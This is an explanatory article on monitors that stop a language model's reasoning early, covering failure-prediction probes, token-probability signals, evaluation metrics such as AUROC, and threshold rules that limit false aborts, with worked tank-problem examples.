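# Early termination of model reasoning: predicting failure and separating recoverable from unrecoverable errors

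## Reasoning traces and monitors that can stop them

Early termination of model reasoning means stopping a language model partway through an attempt at a problem. A separate program, the monitor, reads the attempt as the model generates it and ends it when a score crosses a set limit. The usual motive is to save money. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word, and a model that reasons at length can use tens of thousands of tokens on one question whether or not its answer is right. In the cost comparison in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning accounted for a median 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens.

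### How a model produces a trace

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and that token is added to the input for the next position. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the trace, before it answers. A special marker ends the trace, and the answer follows. Because each token is sampled, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

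In this example problem, a 240-litre tank is a quarter full. A pump adds 12 litres a minute while a leak drains 4. How many minutes will it take to fill the tank? The table shows two attempts at the problem. Its counts are invented, and the next paragraphs explain them.

| Trace up to | Correct attempt | Rollouts correct | Failed attempt | Rollouts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | | 7 of 8 | | 7 of 8 |
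| Step 1 | 240 − 60 = 180 litres to add | 7 of 8 | 240 − 60 = 180 litres to add | 7 of 8 |
| Step 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 litres a minute | 8 of 8 | 12 + 4 = 16 litres a minute | 2 of 8 |
| Step 3 | 180 ÷ 8 = 22.5 minutes | 8 of 8 | 180 ÷ 16 = 11.25 minutes | 0 of 8 |

Someone checks the final answer and labels the whole attempt correct or wrong. For the failed attempt, this label doesn't show that the reasoning first went wrong in step 2, or that step 1 and the division in step 3 are correct.

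Real traces do not come with numbered steps, so researchers have to divide them into steps themselves. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at blank lines, then merges neighbouring blocks until every step has at least 400 tokens. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the definition of a step varies with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. For an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a file editor or a test runner, a convenient step is one action together with its result.

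A prefix is the problem plus the trace up to a given step. Each row of the table describes one prefix of each attempt, and the first row describes the problem alone.

A prefix has many possible futures. To sample some of them, a researcher hands the prefix back to the model and lets it finish several times over, with fresh random draws each time. Each of these completions is a rollout. The continuation value of a prefix is the probability that such a completion ends in a correct answer:

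V(t) = P(correct answer | prefix up to step t)

We cannot observe V(t) directly, so we estimate it as the fraction of rollouts that are correct. For the failed attempt, this estimate drops from about 0.88 after step 1 to 0.25 after step 2. It stays above zero because the model went back over the problem and fixed the sign in two of the eight rollouts. An attempt that contains a mistake can therefore still succeed, although the value below which an attempt counts as lost is a matter of definition.

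These estimates are coarse. With eight rollouts they move in jumps of 0.125, and a prefix with a true value of 0.1 will show no successes 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). They also take a lot of compute. Subhnil and colleagues ran eight rollouts from the bare problem, from each of the first two steps and from every second step after that, with sixteen at some prefixes. That is reasonable for labelling research data, but a live monitor that did the same would use far more compute than it could save by stopping the attempt, so practical monitors use signals that take less compute to obtain.

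### What a monitor can read

Text is the easiest material for a monitor to access. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor for coding agents from small language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the agent's fifth tool step, and every third step after that, the monitor takes the step count and the three most recent actions with their results as input. It outputs a failure score, which estimates how likely the run is to fail if it continues. The monitor doesn't need access to the internals of the agent's model, so an operator can attach it to a commercial system.

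Belkhiter and colleagues note that many closed models return only a summary of their reasoning, so only the provider has the raw trace.

A monitor can also look for signs of uncertainty in the token probabilities, such as probability spread over many candidate tokens or repeated changes in how competing answers rank. Some services return these probabilities along with the text.

The hidden states lie deeper. As a model processes a token it passes the token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which the later layers compute the next token. Reading it requires the model's weights, or at least a serving system that exposes the numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. In its simplest form it computes

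score = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes of this type on agents that play a crafting game or shop on a simulated website. They recorded hundreds of complete episodes, took the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action in each round, attached the final outcome to it, and fitted the weights to predict failure. The agent's own model stays as it was. A good score from such a probe means that something in the hidden state goes along with failure; it does not follow that the model makes any use of that information.

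Training a probe on final labels alone gives every prefix of a failed attempt the label "wrong", even when the prefix contains no error. In the tank example, the prefix ending at step 1 appears in both attempts, once with each label. The probe's best prediction for such a prefix is the average of its labels, which over many attempts is the continuation value. The probe can therefore, in principle, estimate the continuation value without any rollouts. Subhnil and colleagues state that this works only if the hidden states retain everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome, which has to be tested empirically.

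### Judging a failure score

Suppose a monitor scores ten attempts midway, and the operator lets all ten finish to see how they turn out. The figures are invented.

| Attempt | Failure score | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | wrong |
| B | 0.90 | wrong |
| C | 0.80 | correct |
| D | 0.70 | wrong |
| E | 0.60 | wrong |
| F | 0.40 | correct |
| G | 0.30 | correct |
| H | 0.25 | wrong |
| I | 0.15 | correct |
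| J | 0.10 | correct |

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the attempts. It is the fraction of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher score. The five failures and five successes here make 25 pairs. A and B score higher than all five successes, D and E score higher than every success except C, and H scores higher than two. That is 20 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The main probe of Subhnil and colleagues reached 0.81 on completed traces from hard mathematics problems. A classifier that used only simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78, so most of the probe's performance was achievable without access to the model's internals.

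Calibration measures how closely the scores, read as probabilities of failure, match the actual failure rates. The top five scores in the table average 0.79, and four of those five attempts failed; the bottom five average 0.24, and one failed. That is decent calibration, as far as ten attempts can show. A monitor can rank attempts well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.80 because the ranking would not change, but the top five would average about 0.40 even though four of those attempts failed.

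To act on a score, the operator needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the monitor stops attempts A, B, C and D. A, B and D are three of the five failures, but C would have succeeded, so stopping it is a false abort. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lets C finish, but the monitor then stops only A and B. Lowering it to 0.20 stops all five failures, along with three of the five successes. AUROC summarizes the ranking over all possible thresholds, but an operator uses only one, so two monitors with equal AUROC can perform quite differently in use.

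The false abort rate depends on the denominator. Liang and colleagues, who call false aborts "false kills", divide by the number of runs that would have succeeded, which gives one in five at the 0.65 threshold. Dividing by the number of aborted runs would give one in four. In live use, the operator cannot see which aborts were mistakes, because a stopped attempt never gets a final label. Researchers therefore record complete runs and work out afterwards where the monitor would have stopped them. This method is sound as long as the monitor does nothing except stop the run, because the run is the same with or without the monitor until then.

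### Stopping a finished attempt and stopping a failing one

A monitor can end an attempt because the model already has its answer and is only rechecking it, or because the attempt is heading for a wrong answer. Both are called early stopping, but they require different evidence.

Stopping models once they have reached their final answer has saved many tokens. *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut traces at successive points, forced the model to answer at each one, and compared those answers with its final answer. In 71% of traces, the answer at the halfway point already matched the final one. The system trains the model to propose stopping points, and a small classifier that relies mostly on token probabilities accepts or rejects each proposal. Across four benchmarks, the average trace shrank from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, while accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%.

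Other methods also cut reasoning that continues after the model has reached an answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then continued for another 452. The paper's method, SAGE, extends several candidate traces one step at a time, keeps those the model gives the highest average probability, and ends a trace when the closing marker is among the likely continuations. Used as part of training, SAGE cut Qwen3-8B's responses on a competition mathematics set from 18,342 tokens to 9,183 with no loss of accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*. The TRACES system of Belkhiter and colleagues labels each step by type and stops once verification and concluding remarks start to replace restatements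 of the problem and recalled definitions. It saves 20% to 50% of tokens at similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, but has to be more cautious about stopping on harder ones.

None of this rescues failing attempts, which are the subject here. The ESTAR classifier learns whether stopping now would preserve the model's own final answer, right or wrong. On the failed tank attempt, it could meet that criterion by stopping after step 3 and returning the wrong answer, 11.25 minutes, a little sooner.

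Abandoning failing runs early could save about as much as stopping successful runs once the code is correct. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents and checked each intermediate version of the code against tests that the agents never saw. For Qwen3.6-27B in one agent program, perfect hindsight would have saved 75% of the cost. Ending successful runs as soon as the code was correct accounted for 39 percentage points of that saving, and abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded accounted for the other 36. These figures are upper limits because no real monitor has perfect hindsight. Yang and colleagues regard giving up early as the larger open problem.

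Failed runs also tend to be long. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that a Qwen model in thinking mode accumulated an average of 79,200 tokens of context in failed runs, against 44,400 in successful ones. Part of the reason is that failed commands add error messages and diagnostic output to the history, which the model has to process again on every turn. The pattern has exceptions (one Gemma model accumulated more context when it succeeded), and hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, so the gap doesn't measure how much a monitor could save. Operators also can't rely on agents to warn that they are likely to fail. The five frontier agents in *BAGEN* (2026) were consistently over-optimistic and kept working on tasks they were unlikely to complete.

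### Four things to do about a forecast of failure

Once a monitor forecasts failure, the operator has four options. One is to continue anyway, since the forecast may be a false alarm or the model may correct itself, as it did in two of the eight rollouts from the mistaken step 2. Another is to discard the trace and retry from the original problem, which works seven times out of eight in the tank example. Ruan and colleagues suggest using the computation saved by aborts for these retries.

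Repair keeps part of the failed attempt. Here it would mean keeping step 1 and regenerating from step 2. This avoids repeating correct work, but a person or program has to identify where the correct part ends.

The last option is to give up, either by returning no answer or by passing the problem to a person or a stronger model. Models seldom do this unless prompted. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave five open models puzzles in which they had to combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Without a prompt that invited refusal, the models almost never declined, even at the hardest level, where Qwen3-8B got more than 65% wrong. When Qwen3-32B kept working on puzzles that it usually failed, it used two to three times as many tokens as when it refused.

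## Signals that predict a wrong answer, and how early they appear

The decision to continue, retry, repair or give up on an attempt depends on a failure score. A monitor can compute this score from the question before the model writes anything, or from the hidden states, token probabilities and text produced during the attempt. In each case, the score comes from a small classifier or a threshold fitted to recorded attempts labeled by whether the final answer was correct.

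### The question and the model's expressions of confidence

A model processes the whole question before it writes its first token, and the hidden state at the question's last token can carry information from all of it. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on this hidden state to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They pooled questions from several mathematics benchmarks, balanced the solved and unsolved ones, trained the classifiers on 80% of them and tested on the rest. For four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the classifiers were right on 97% to 99% of the test questions.

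Each model always chose the most probable next token, so it gave only one answer per question, and "unsolved" means that answer was wrong. The resulting score applies to the question as a whole, so both attempts at the tank problem would receive the same score, even though one succeeds and the other fails.

Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that uses only the text. They collected phrases such as "no mistake" and "not 100% sure" from each model's traces, kept the ones whose frequency best predicted the final label, and sorted them into confident and uncertain. They then divided each trace into equal stages, for example 50, and measured the density of each kind of phrase in each stage. The failure score is the share of stages so far in which uncertain phrases outnumber confident ones. If that happens in eight of the first ten stages, the score is 0.8. The monitor stops the attempt once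 the score passes a threshold.

When uncertain phrases predominated near the end of a trace, the answer was wrong every time for all four models, whereas it was right 80% to 98% of the time when confident phrases predominated. On 1,055 programming problems, the score from the first 2% of the trace classified 97% to 100% of attempts correctly.

When either monitor predicts failure, the system tells the model that the question is beyond its capability and has it write a short outline of an approach instead. The headline saving of 62.7% to 93.6% of tokens covers only the questions the models got wrong and uses the better of the two monitors for each model. The baseline is runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which nearly all the wrong attempts reached. Across both monitors, the savings ranged from 17.4% to 93.6%. The lowest was for GPT-oss-20B with the hidden-state monitor, because the model sometimes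 began an outline, rejected it and started reasoning again.

Accuracy over all questions fell by at most 3.1 percentage points, and the model with that drop lost about 4% of the questions it would have solved. A system prompt that encouraged the models to decline hard problems saved less than 5% of tokens at the same limit.

### Hidden states during reasoning

To tell apart two attempts at the same question, a monitor has to read something from the attempts themselves. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, do this for attempts that run side by side. Their system, STEP, starts 64 traces on one problem and drops the least promising as it goes. It treats each paragraph as a step and takes the hidden state h from the model's last layer at the end of the step. A two-layer network turns that into a score:

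score = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

W₁ and W₂ are weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle layer has 512 units, so the network can respond to combinations of features that a single weighted sum would miss. A high score means the attempt looks likely to succeed, and a trace's overall score is the average of its step scores so far.

For each model, the training data consisted of 5,000 correct and 5,000 wrong traces on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Every step was labelled correct or wrong according to its trace's final answer. The STEP paper acknowledges that this makes the labels noisy, but accepts the noise because labelling individual steps is expensive.

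STEP drops a trace whenever the server runs out of memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token of every running trace, and 64 long traces fill the available space. Ordinary serving software then pauses some traces until others finish, but STEP deletes the trace with the lowest average score. It chooses the final answer by a vote over the remaining traces' answers, weighted by their scores.

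STEP cut the running time by 45% to 70% on average and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with finishing all 64 traces and taking a majority vote. Most of the time saved can come from less waiting in the queue. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 2025 HMMT problems, STEP cut 1,526 seconds of waiting but only 232 seconds of generation.

Comparing voting methods with no traces dropped is a better test of the score. On the same 64 finished traces per problem, that model's accuracy was 70.0% with a plain majority vote and 75.8% with votes weighted by STEP's scores. Weights from a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning steps gave 71.7%. The small network therefore extracts useful information from the hidden states. But to choose which traces to drop, STEP only has to rank them against each other, so it still keeps the best-scoring ones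 when all 64 are heading for a wrong answer.

### Token probabilities

Suppose the model working on the tank problem has just written "12" and is about to produce the next symbol. The table shows three invented sets of probabilities.

| Case | Minus sign | Plus sign | Something else | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
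| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is the sum of −p ln p over all candidates, where p is a candidate's probability. Margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. Case C is an exact tie, so it has the smallest margin, but its entropy is lower than B's because the probability is split between only two candidates.

Neither the entropy nor the margin depends on which candidate is correct. If the model gave the mistaken plus sign a probability of 0.90 and the minus sign 0.08, both would be the same as in case A. A monitor that uses them can detect when the model is uncertain, but it will miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

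*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) combines five such measures: entropy, margin, the negative logarithm of the top probability, the number of candidates needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the share of candidates nearly tied with the leader. A simple classifier takes the average and maximum of each measure over a prefix, ten numbers in all. This requires only one attempt and no access to the model's weights. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro return probabilities for only the top 20 candidates, which makes the averages less reliable for those models.

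### The roles that sentences play

A monitor can also look at the purpose of each sentence in the reasoning rather than what it claims. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tried this on Boolean satisfiability problems, where the model must decide whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false values that meet every condition in a list. For example, "A or B" and "not A or B" are satisfiable together because setting B to true meets both, while "A" and "not A" are not. A separate program determines the correct answer.

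Sourav and Balwani used simple text rules to label the role of each sentence in the trace as planning, assigning a value, verifying, backtracking, finalizing or other. From the sequence of labels, they computed the share of each role, how often the trace returned to a recent pattern, and how varied the transitions between roles were. They set a threshold for each model using that model's correct traces on half of the problems, then tested the monitor on the other half.

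The monitor flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, with a median lead of 23 sentences. It flagged 78.2% of OLMo2-13B's, with a median lead of 17.5 sentences, but only 35.7% of Llama3-70B's, with a median lead of zero.

These figures don't include a false abort rate, and a monitor that flagged every trace at its first sentence would beat them all. For Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B, the score ranked wrong traces above correct ones better than chance only near the end of the trace. Llama3-8B's wrong traces average about 40 sentences, so a flag 23 sentences before the answer comes around the middle, where the score could barely separate wrong traces from correct ones, and many of the early flags may have been luck.

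The patterns also don't carry over from one model to another. Compared with correct traces from Qwen3-14B on the same problems, Llama3-8B's wrong traces were shorter (40 sentences versus 60), spent more of their sentences on verification and varied less in how they moved between roles. Sourav and Balwani call this "premature verification collapse". Most of the contrast disappears when Llama3-8B's wrong traces are compared with its own correct ones, so much of it was evidently a difference in style between models. The wrong traces average 40.7 sentences and the correct ones 41.1, and the wrong traces contain slightly less verification. In OLMo2-13B, the wrong traces were more varied than the correct ones. Only backtracking was more common in wrong traces for all three models tested this way.

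On unsatisfiable problems, the approach gave almost no early warning. The typical error was claiming that a satisfying assignment existed. Features of the complete reasoning trace separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91, even without the features tied to the answer. Features from only the sentences before the answer gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57.

### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

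A monitor that waits longer has more evidence but can save less computation. To measure how the evidence grows, Thoria and colleagues computed their ten features over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the whole trace. They trained a classifier for each length in each of 23 configurations, where a configuration is one model on one benchmark or on one difficulty level of a benchmark. The benchmarks covered school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

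The metric for each classifier is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged attempts that really fail, and recall is the share of failures that the classifier flags. Random scores give a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate, so 0.4 is well above chance when 10% of attempts fail but no better than chance when 40% do.

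Thoria and colleagues found two patterns. For Gemma4-31B on programming problems, PR-AUC peaked at 0.43 with the first 256 tokens and fell to 0.37 with the whole trace. They call this committed failure, in which the model settles on a wrong path early and later tokens only add noise. The window with the best PR-AUC marks the "commitment point". For GPT-4o on competition mathematics, PR-AUC rose from 0.38 with the first 128 tokens to 0.55 with the whole trace. They call this persistent uncertainty, because the model never settles and more text keeps adding information.

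They classified 14 configurations as committed and nine as persistent. Their framework predicts that some early window will beat the whole trace in committed configurations and that none will in persistent ones. The prediction held in 20 of the 23 configurations, including all 14 committed ones. In the other three, all persistent, the best early window beat the whole trace by only about 0.002.

That count overstates the evidence. A configuration was classified as committed only if an early window showed an advantage, so those 14 could not have contradicted the prediction. Choosing the best of several windows also favours a positive result, because the largest of several noisy differences is usually above zero even when no real difference exists. The advantage in the committed configurations averaged only 0.013. The more useful finding for a monitor is that waiting beyond the first few hundred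 tokens often did little to improve the forecast in these configurations.

A lower PR-AUC over a longer window does not show that the model had committed to a path. Averaging over a longer window mixes informative tokens with routine ones, which could lower PR-AUC even if the path were still open. Sampling rollouts from the prefix would settle this, but Thoria and colleagues did not do so. Their labels also describe configurations rather than individual traces, so an operator can't use them to tell which of the two types a running trace belongs to.

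### Why agreement between samples can mislead

A common way to check an answer is to sample several attempts and see how many agree. This works when the model is unsure, because its wrong answers tend to differ. It fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. If 15 attempts at the tank problem all add the leak's rate to the pump's instead of subtracting it, all 15 will answer 11.25 minutes, and they will agree as fully as 15 correct attempts would.

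Such a mistake can persist even when the model starts over. Sourav and Balwani took 52 unsatisfiable problems for which Llama3-70B had wrongly claimed that a satisfying assignment existed, and asked it to solve each one again from scratch. It got six right. With a prompt that told it to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions, it got 44 right, though this prompt also mentioned that the formula might be unsatisfiable.

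Agreement among repeated attempts is still a strong signal. On graduate-level science questions, Thoria and colleagues found that the agreement rate among 15 attempts reached a PR-AUC of about 0.78, while their token-probability score from a single attempt reached about 0.42. Adding the token features to the agreement rate raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045 in the three models tested. However, the test had only 198 questions, too few to make the gain in any single model statistically clear.

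The token score can also identify questions that don't need extra samples. For Gemma4-31B, skipping the 15-attempt check on the 30% of questions with the most confident scores missed none of the 20 questions on which the majority vote was wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, the check could be skipped on at most 20% of questions without missing a wrong majority vote.

### Early and late instability

Hesitation can come before a successful correction as well as before a failure. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked at when it happens. At each token they compute

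instability = D + H

where H is the entropy and D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the probabilities have changed since the previous token. D is zero when nothing has changed and at most 0.69. The score for a trace is its highest instability at any token.

On 300 grade-school mathematics problems with two small models, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. Nearly all of its predictive power came from entropy. Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately in only one model, where peak entropy alone gave an AUROC of 0.650, peak D alone gave 0.511, which is close to guessing, and the combination gave 0.657.

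The position of the instability peak also helped predict whether an answer was correct. In 100 traces from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, 46% of answers were correct when instability peaked in the first quarter of the trace, compared with 14% when it peaked in the second half. Chen and colleagues call early instability corrective and late instability destructive, and suggest that an early disturbance leaves the model enough time to stabilize.

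Only 14 traces had a late peak, and two of them were correct. The same ordering appeared when the analysis covered only the first 50 tokens, which makes it less likely that traces with late peaks fail simply because the response is about to end. But the study did not test how often the model could still reach the right answer when restarted from a peak. An early peak may mark a difficult choice that the model got right the first time rather than an error it later corrected.

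The relation can also reverse. The same Llama model answered only 2.7% of questions correctly on a test of logical reading comprehension, and the AUROC there was 0.05, meaning the few correct answers nearly always had higher instability than the wrong ones. Most of the errors came from traces that showed little hesitation.

### A weak signal after 50 tokens

Some failed attempts never reach an answer. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 200 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished reasoning in 113 attempts, and 96.5% of those answers were correct. The other 87 attempts reached the limit before finishing, and only 11.5% of them were correct. Their token use works out to about 65%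 of the total.

In a second run, Oladri and colleagues trained probes to predict which attempts would finish. After 50 tokens, a probe on the hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.615, against 0.541 for a classifier using entropy and repeated phrases. The probe did no better with more text, staying between 0.56 and 0.615 at nine positions from 50 to 300 tokens.

The probe's average advantage over the text-based classifier was very small, at 0.035 (p = 0.063). Oladri and colleagues also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so 0.45 became 0.55. If they did so separately for each test group of about 40 problems, a probe with no information would average roughly 0.58.

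The probe is also limited to predicting whether the model will stop, which is a narrower target than a wrong answer. Some of the endless traces may have occurred because the model always chose the most probable next token, a setting that DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. Oladri and colleagues conclude that the probe is not accurate enough for practical use.

### Length and difficulty as rival explanations

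Wrong traces are often longer than correct ones, and hard questions produce more failures than easy ones. A failure score could therefore predict wrong answers by measuring only length or difficulty, not the quality of the reasoning. Such a score may still help in deciding when to give up, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to retry, because the question stays the same. The studies differ in how thoroughly they rule out length and difficulty as explanations.

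| Study | Treatment of length | Treatment of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Question score: no trace exists yet. Phrase score: uses percentages of the finished trace | Tests within and across benchmarks |
| Liang and colleagues (STEP) | Ranking test uses percentages of the finished trace | Compares traces on the same question |
| Thoria and colleagues | Fixed token windows; removes text after the answer | Separates difficulty levels in some cases |
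| Sourav and Balwani | No comparison with a length-only monitor | Compares traces on the same problem; adjusts scores for difficulty level |
| Chen and colleagues | Repeats the test on the first 50 tokens | Compares different questions |
| Oladri and colleagues | Probes at fixed token positions | Checks problem number, but not against the probe |

The simplest control for length is to give the monitor the same number of tokens from every trace. This matters most for scores based on a maximum, since a longer trace has more chances to produce a high value. When Chen and colleagues restricted their score to the first 50 tokens, its AUROC on grade-school mathematics fell from 0.64–0.71 to 0.57–0.65 across six models. Some of the signal therefore does not depend on length. The lost part may have come from length or from real information later in the trace.

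Text after the answer can also distort a score, as Thoria and colleagues found when they used token scores to decide which questions needed 15 attempts. At a skip rate of 20%, scores from Gemma4-31B's full output caught 65% of the questions that the majority vote got wrong. Scores that excluded the text after the answer caught all of them.

A percentage of the finished trace is a worse window for measuring a signal than a fixed number of tokens. The first 2% of a 3,000-token trace is 60 tokens, while the first 2% of a 30,000-token trace is 600. A live monitor could not use the phrase score of Zhang and colleagues in this form, because the final length isn't known yet, and the larger sample from long traces could itself reveal the outcome. STEP's ranking test has the same weakness. On one AIME question, wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300. The problem is smaller in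 live use, because all 64 traces start together and have produced roughly similar amounts of text when STEP drops one.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. Suppose a test pool contains 100 questions from an easy contest and 100 from a hard one, and the model solves 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones. A classifier that only recognizes the contest will be right 90% of the time, but it can't identify which easy questions the model will fail. The near-perfect results from the question's hidden state are open to this objection. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested within GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy fell to between 70% and 89%. Within Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it was between 89% and 96%.

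Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop on GSM8K to its small number of unsolved questions, but recognizing the benchmark could also explain part of it. They accept that their signal may partly reflect difficulty, which varies even within a single benchmark. They also found that solved questions near the classifier's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those farther away, as expected if the signal measures difficulty.

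A classifier trained on Humanity's Last Exam also flagged 90% to 100% of the GSM8K and AIME questions that the models failed. But this figure leaves out the questions they solved, so a classifier that flagged every question would score 100%.

Problem difficulty may predict which attempts never finish better than the probe does. Later problems in an AIME paper tend to be harder, and Oladri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a problem's number and whether the model finished. They conclude that difficulty is only a weak predictor because this correlation explains less than 19% of the variance. But if the finished and unfinished groups are similar in size, and problem numbers are roughly normally distributed within each, a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, well above the probe's 0.615.

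Comparing attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant. STEP sampled 256 traces for each question and counted how often a correct trace scored higher than a wrong one. Its network did better on this measure than average token confidence, even early in the traces. This is the best evidence among these studies that a score can reflect something about the attempt itself. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison against simple features such as token count, like the one Subhnil and colleagues made for their probe.

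## False aborts and stopping rules with guarantees

An obvious way to set the threshold for a failure score is to stop an attempt once its chance of failure reaches 99%. Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't make that rule safe. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give an example in which the score takes only two values. Scaled to 100,000 attempts, it looks like this:

| Failure score | Attempts | Attempts that would succeed |
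|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 99,000 | 495 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |

If a monitor stops every attempt scoring above 0.99, about 99.5% of the attempts it stops would have failed. But it also stops 495 of the 995 attempts that would have succeeded, a false abort rate of about 50%. To limit false aborts, the operator has to set the threshold using the scores of successful attempts.

### Why repeated checks add up

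A live monitor checks an attempt many times and stops it if it fails any check. The number of attempts it stops that would have succeeded therefore depends on how much the checks' mistakes overlap, as well as on how often each check is wrong. Suppose 1,000 attempts would succeed if left to finish, and the monitor makes ten checks, each of which would pass 99% of them. If all ten checks fail the same 10 attempts, 990 survive. If each check fails a different 10, 900 survive. If the mistakes are independent, about 904 survive (0.99 to the tenth power is 90.4%).

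If each of n checks has a false abort rate of p, the combined rate is between p and np. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. The same calculation applies across attempts. If a system tries a task ten times and a person reviews every alarm, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one false alarm across the ten attempts.

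An operator can deal with this by giving each check its own threshold and measuring how many successful traces pass every check, or by setting one threshold for the highest score in the whole trace.

### A cascade of gates

Ruan and colleagues place a gate at each of an agent's first six rounds, where a round is one action and the environment's response. Each gate has its own threshold and its own linear probe, trained on the episodes still running at that round. If the probe's failure score exceeds the threshold, the episode ends.

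To set a threshold, they require the gate to pass a minimum share of the successful episodes in a calibration set, called its recall budget. The share observed in a small sample could be high by luck, so they use the Clopper–Pearson lower bound instead. This is the true pass rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. The bound is 95.3% if a gate passes 99 of 100 successes and 93.8% if it passes 98. A gate with a 95% budget can therefore stop only one of the 100, even though stopping five would leave an observed pass rate of 95%. If a gate has too few calibration successes to support its budget, it stops nothing.

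The next step is to divide the permitted losses among the gates. An early gate can save more computation, but its probe may have little information to use. Ruan and colleagues try six budgets per gate, from 85% to 100%, which makes 46,656 combinations. They simulate each combination on a separate validation set and keep those that retain enough successes across all six gates. They require retention two percentage points above the target, because with so many candidates, some will meet the target by chance. They then choose the remaining combination that saves the most tokens.

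An optional last step gives a formal guarantee. The operator freezes the chosen cascade, runs it on new successful episodes and computes one Clopper–Pearson bound on the share that survive every gate. That share accounts for any overlap between the gates' mistakes. The bound holds regardless of how many combinations the search tried, because the search didn't use the new episodes.

Ruan and colleagues tested the cascade with three small models in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They recorded 800 episodes per model in each environment, with eight episodes for each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four for each of 200 tasks in WebShop. They randomly split the tasks 20 times, each time using 20% for calibration, 20% for validation and 60% for testing. The table gives the average percentage of generated tokens saved at two retention targets.

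| Environment and model | Best single gate, 90% | Cascade, 90% | Best single gate, 95% | Cascade, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 14.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 8.0 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 41.5 |

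The cascade saved more than the best single gate in every case. Its relative advantage was largest on WebShop with Llama, where the probe performed close to chance until after the second round. Giving every gate the same budget usually saved nothing, and saved at most 8.3%.

Most of the useful information came from the hidden states. At the 95% target on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the probes saved 41.6% of tokens, while a monitor that used only outward signs, such as token probabilities and error messages, saved 9.9%. Adding those signs to the probes did not improve them further.

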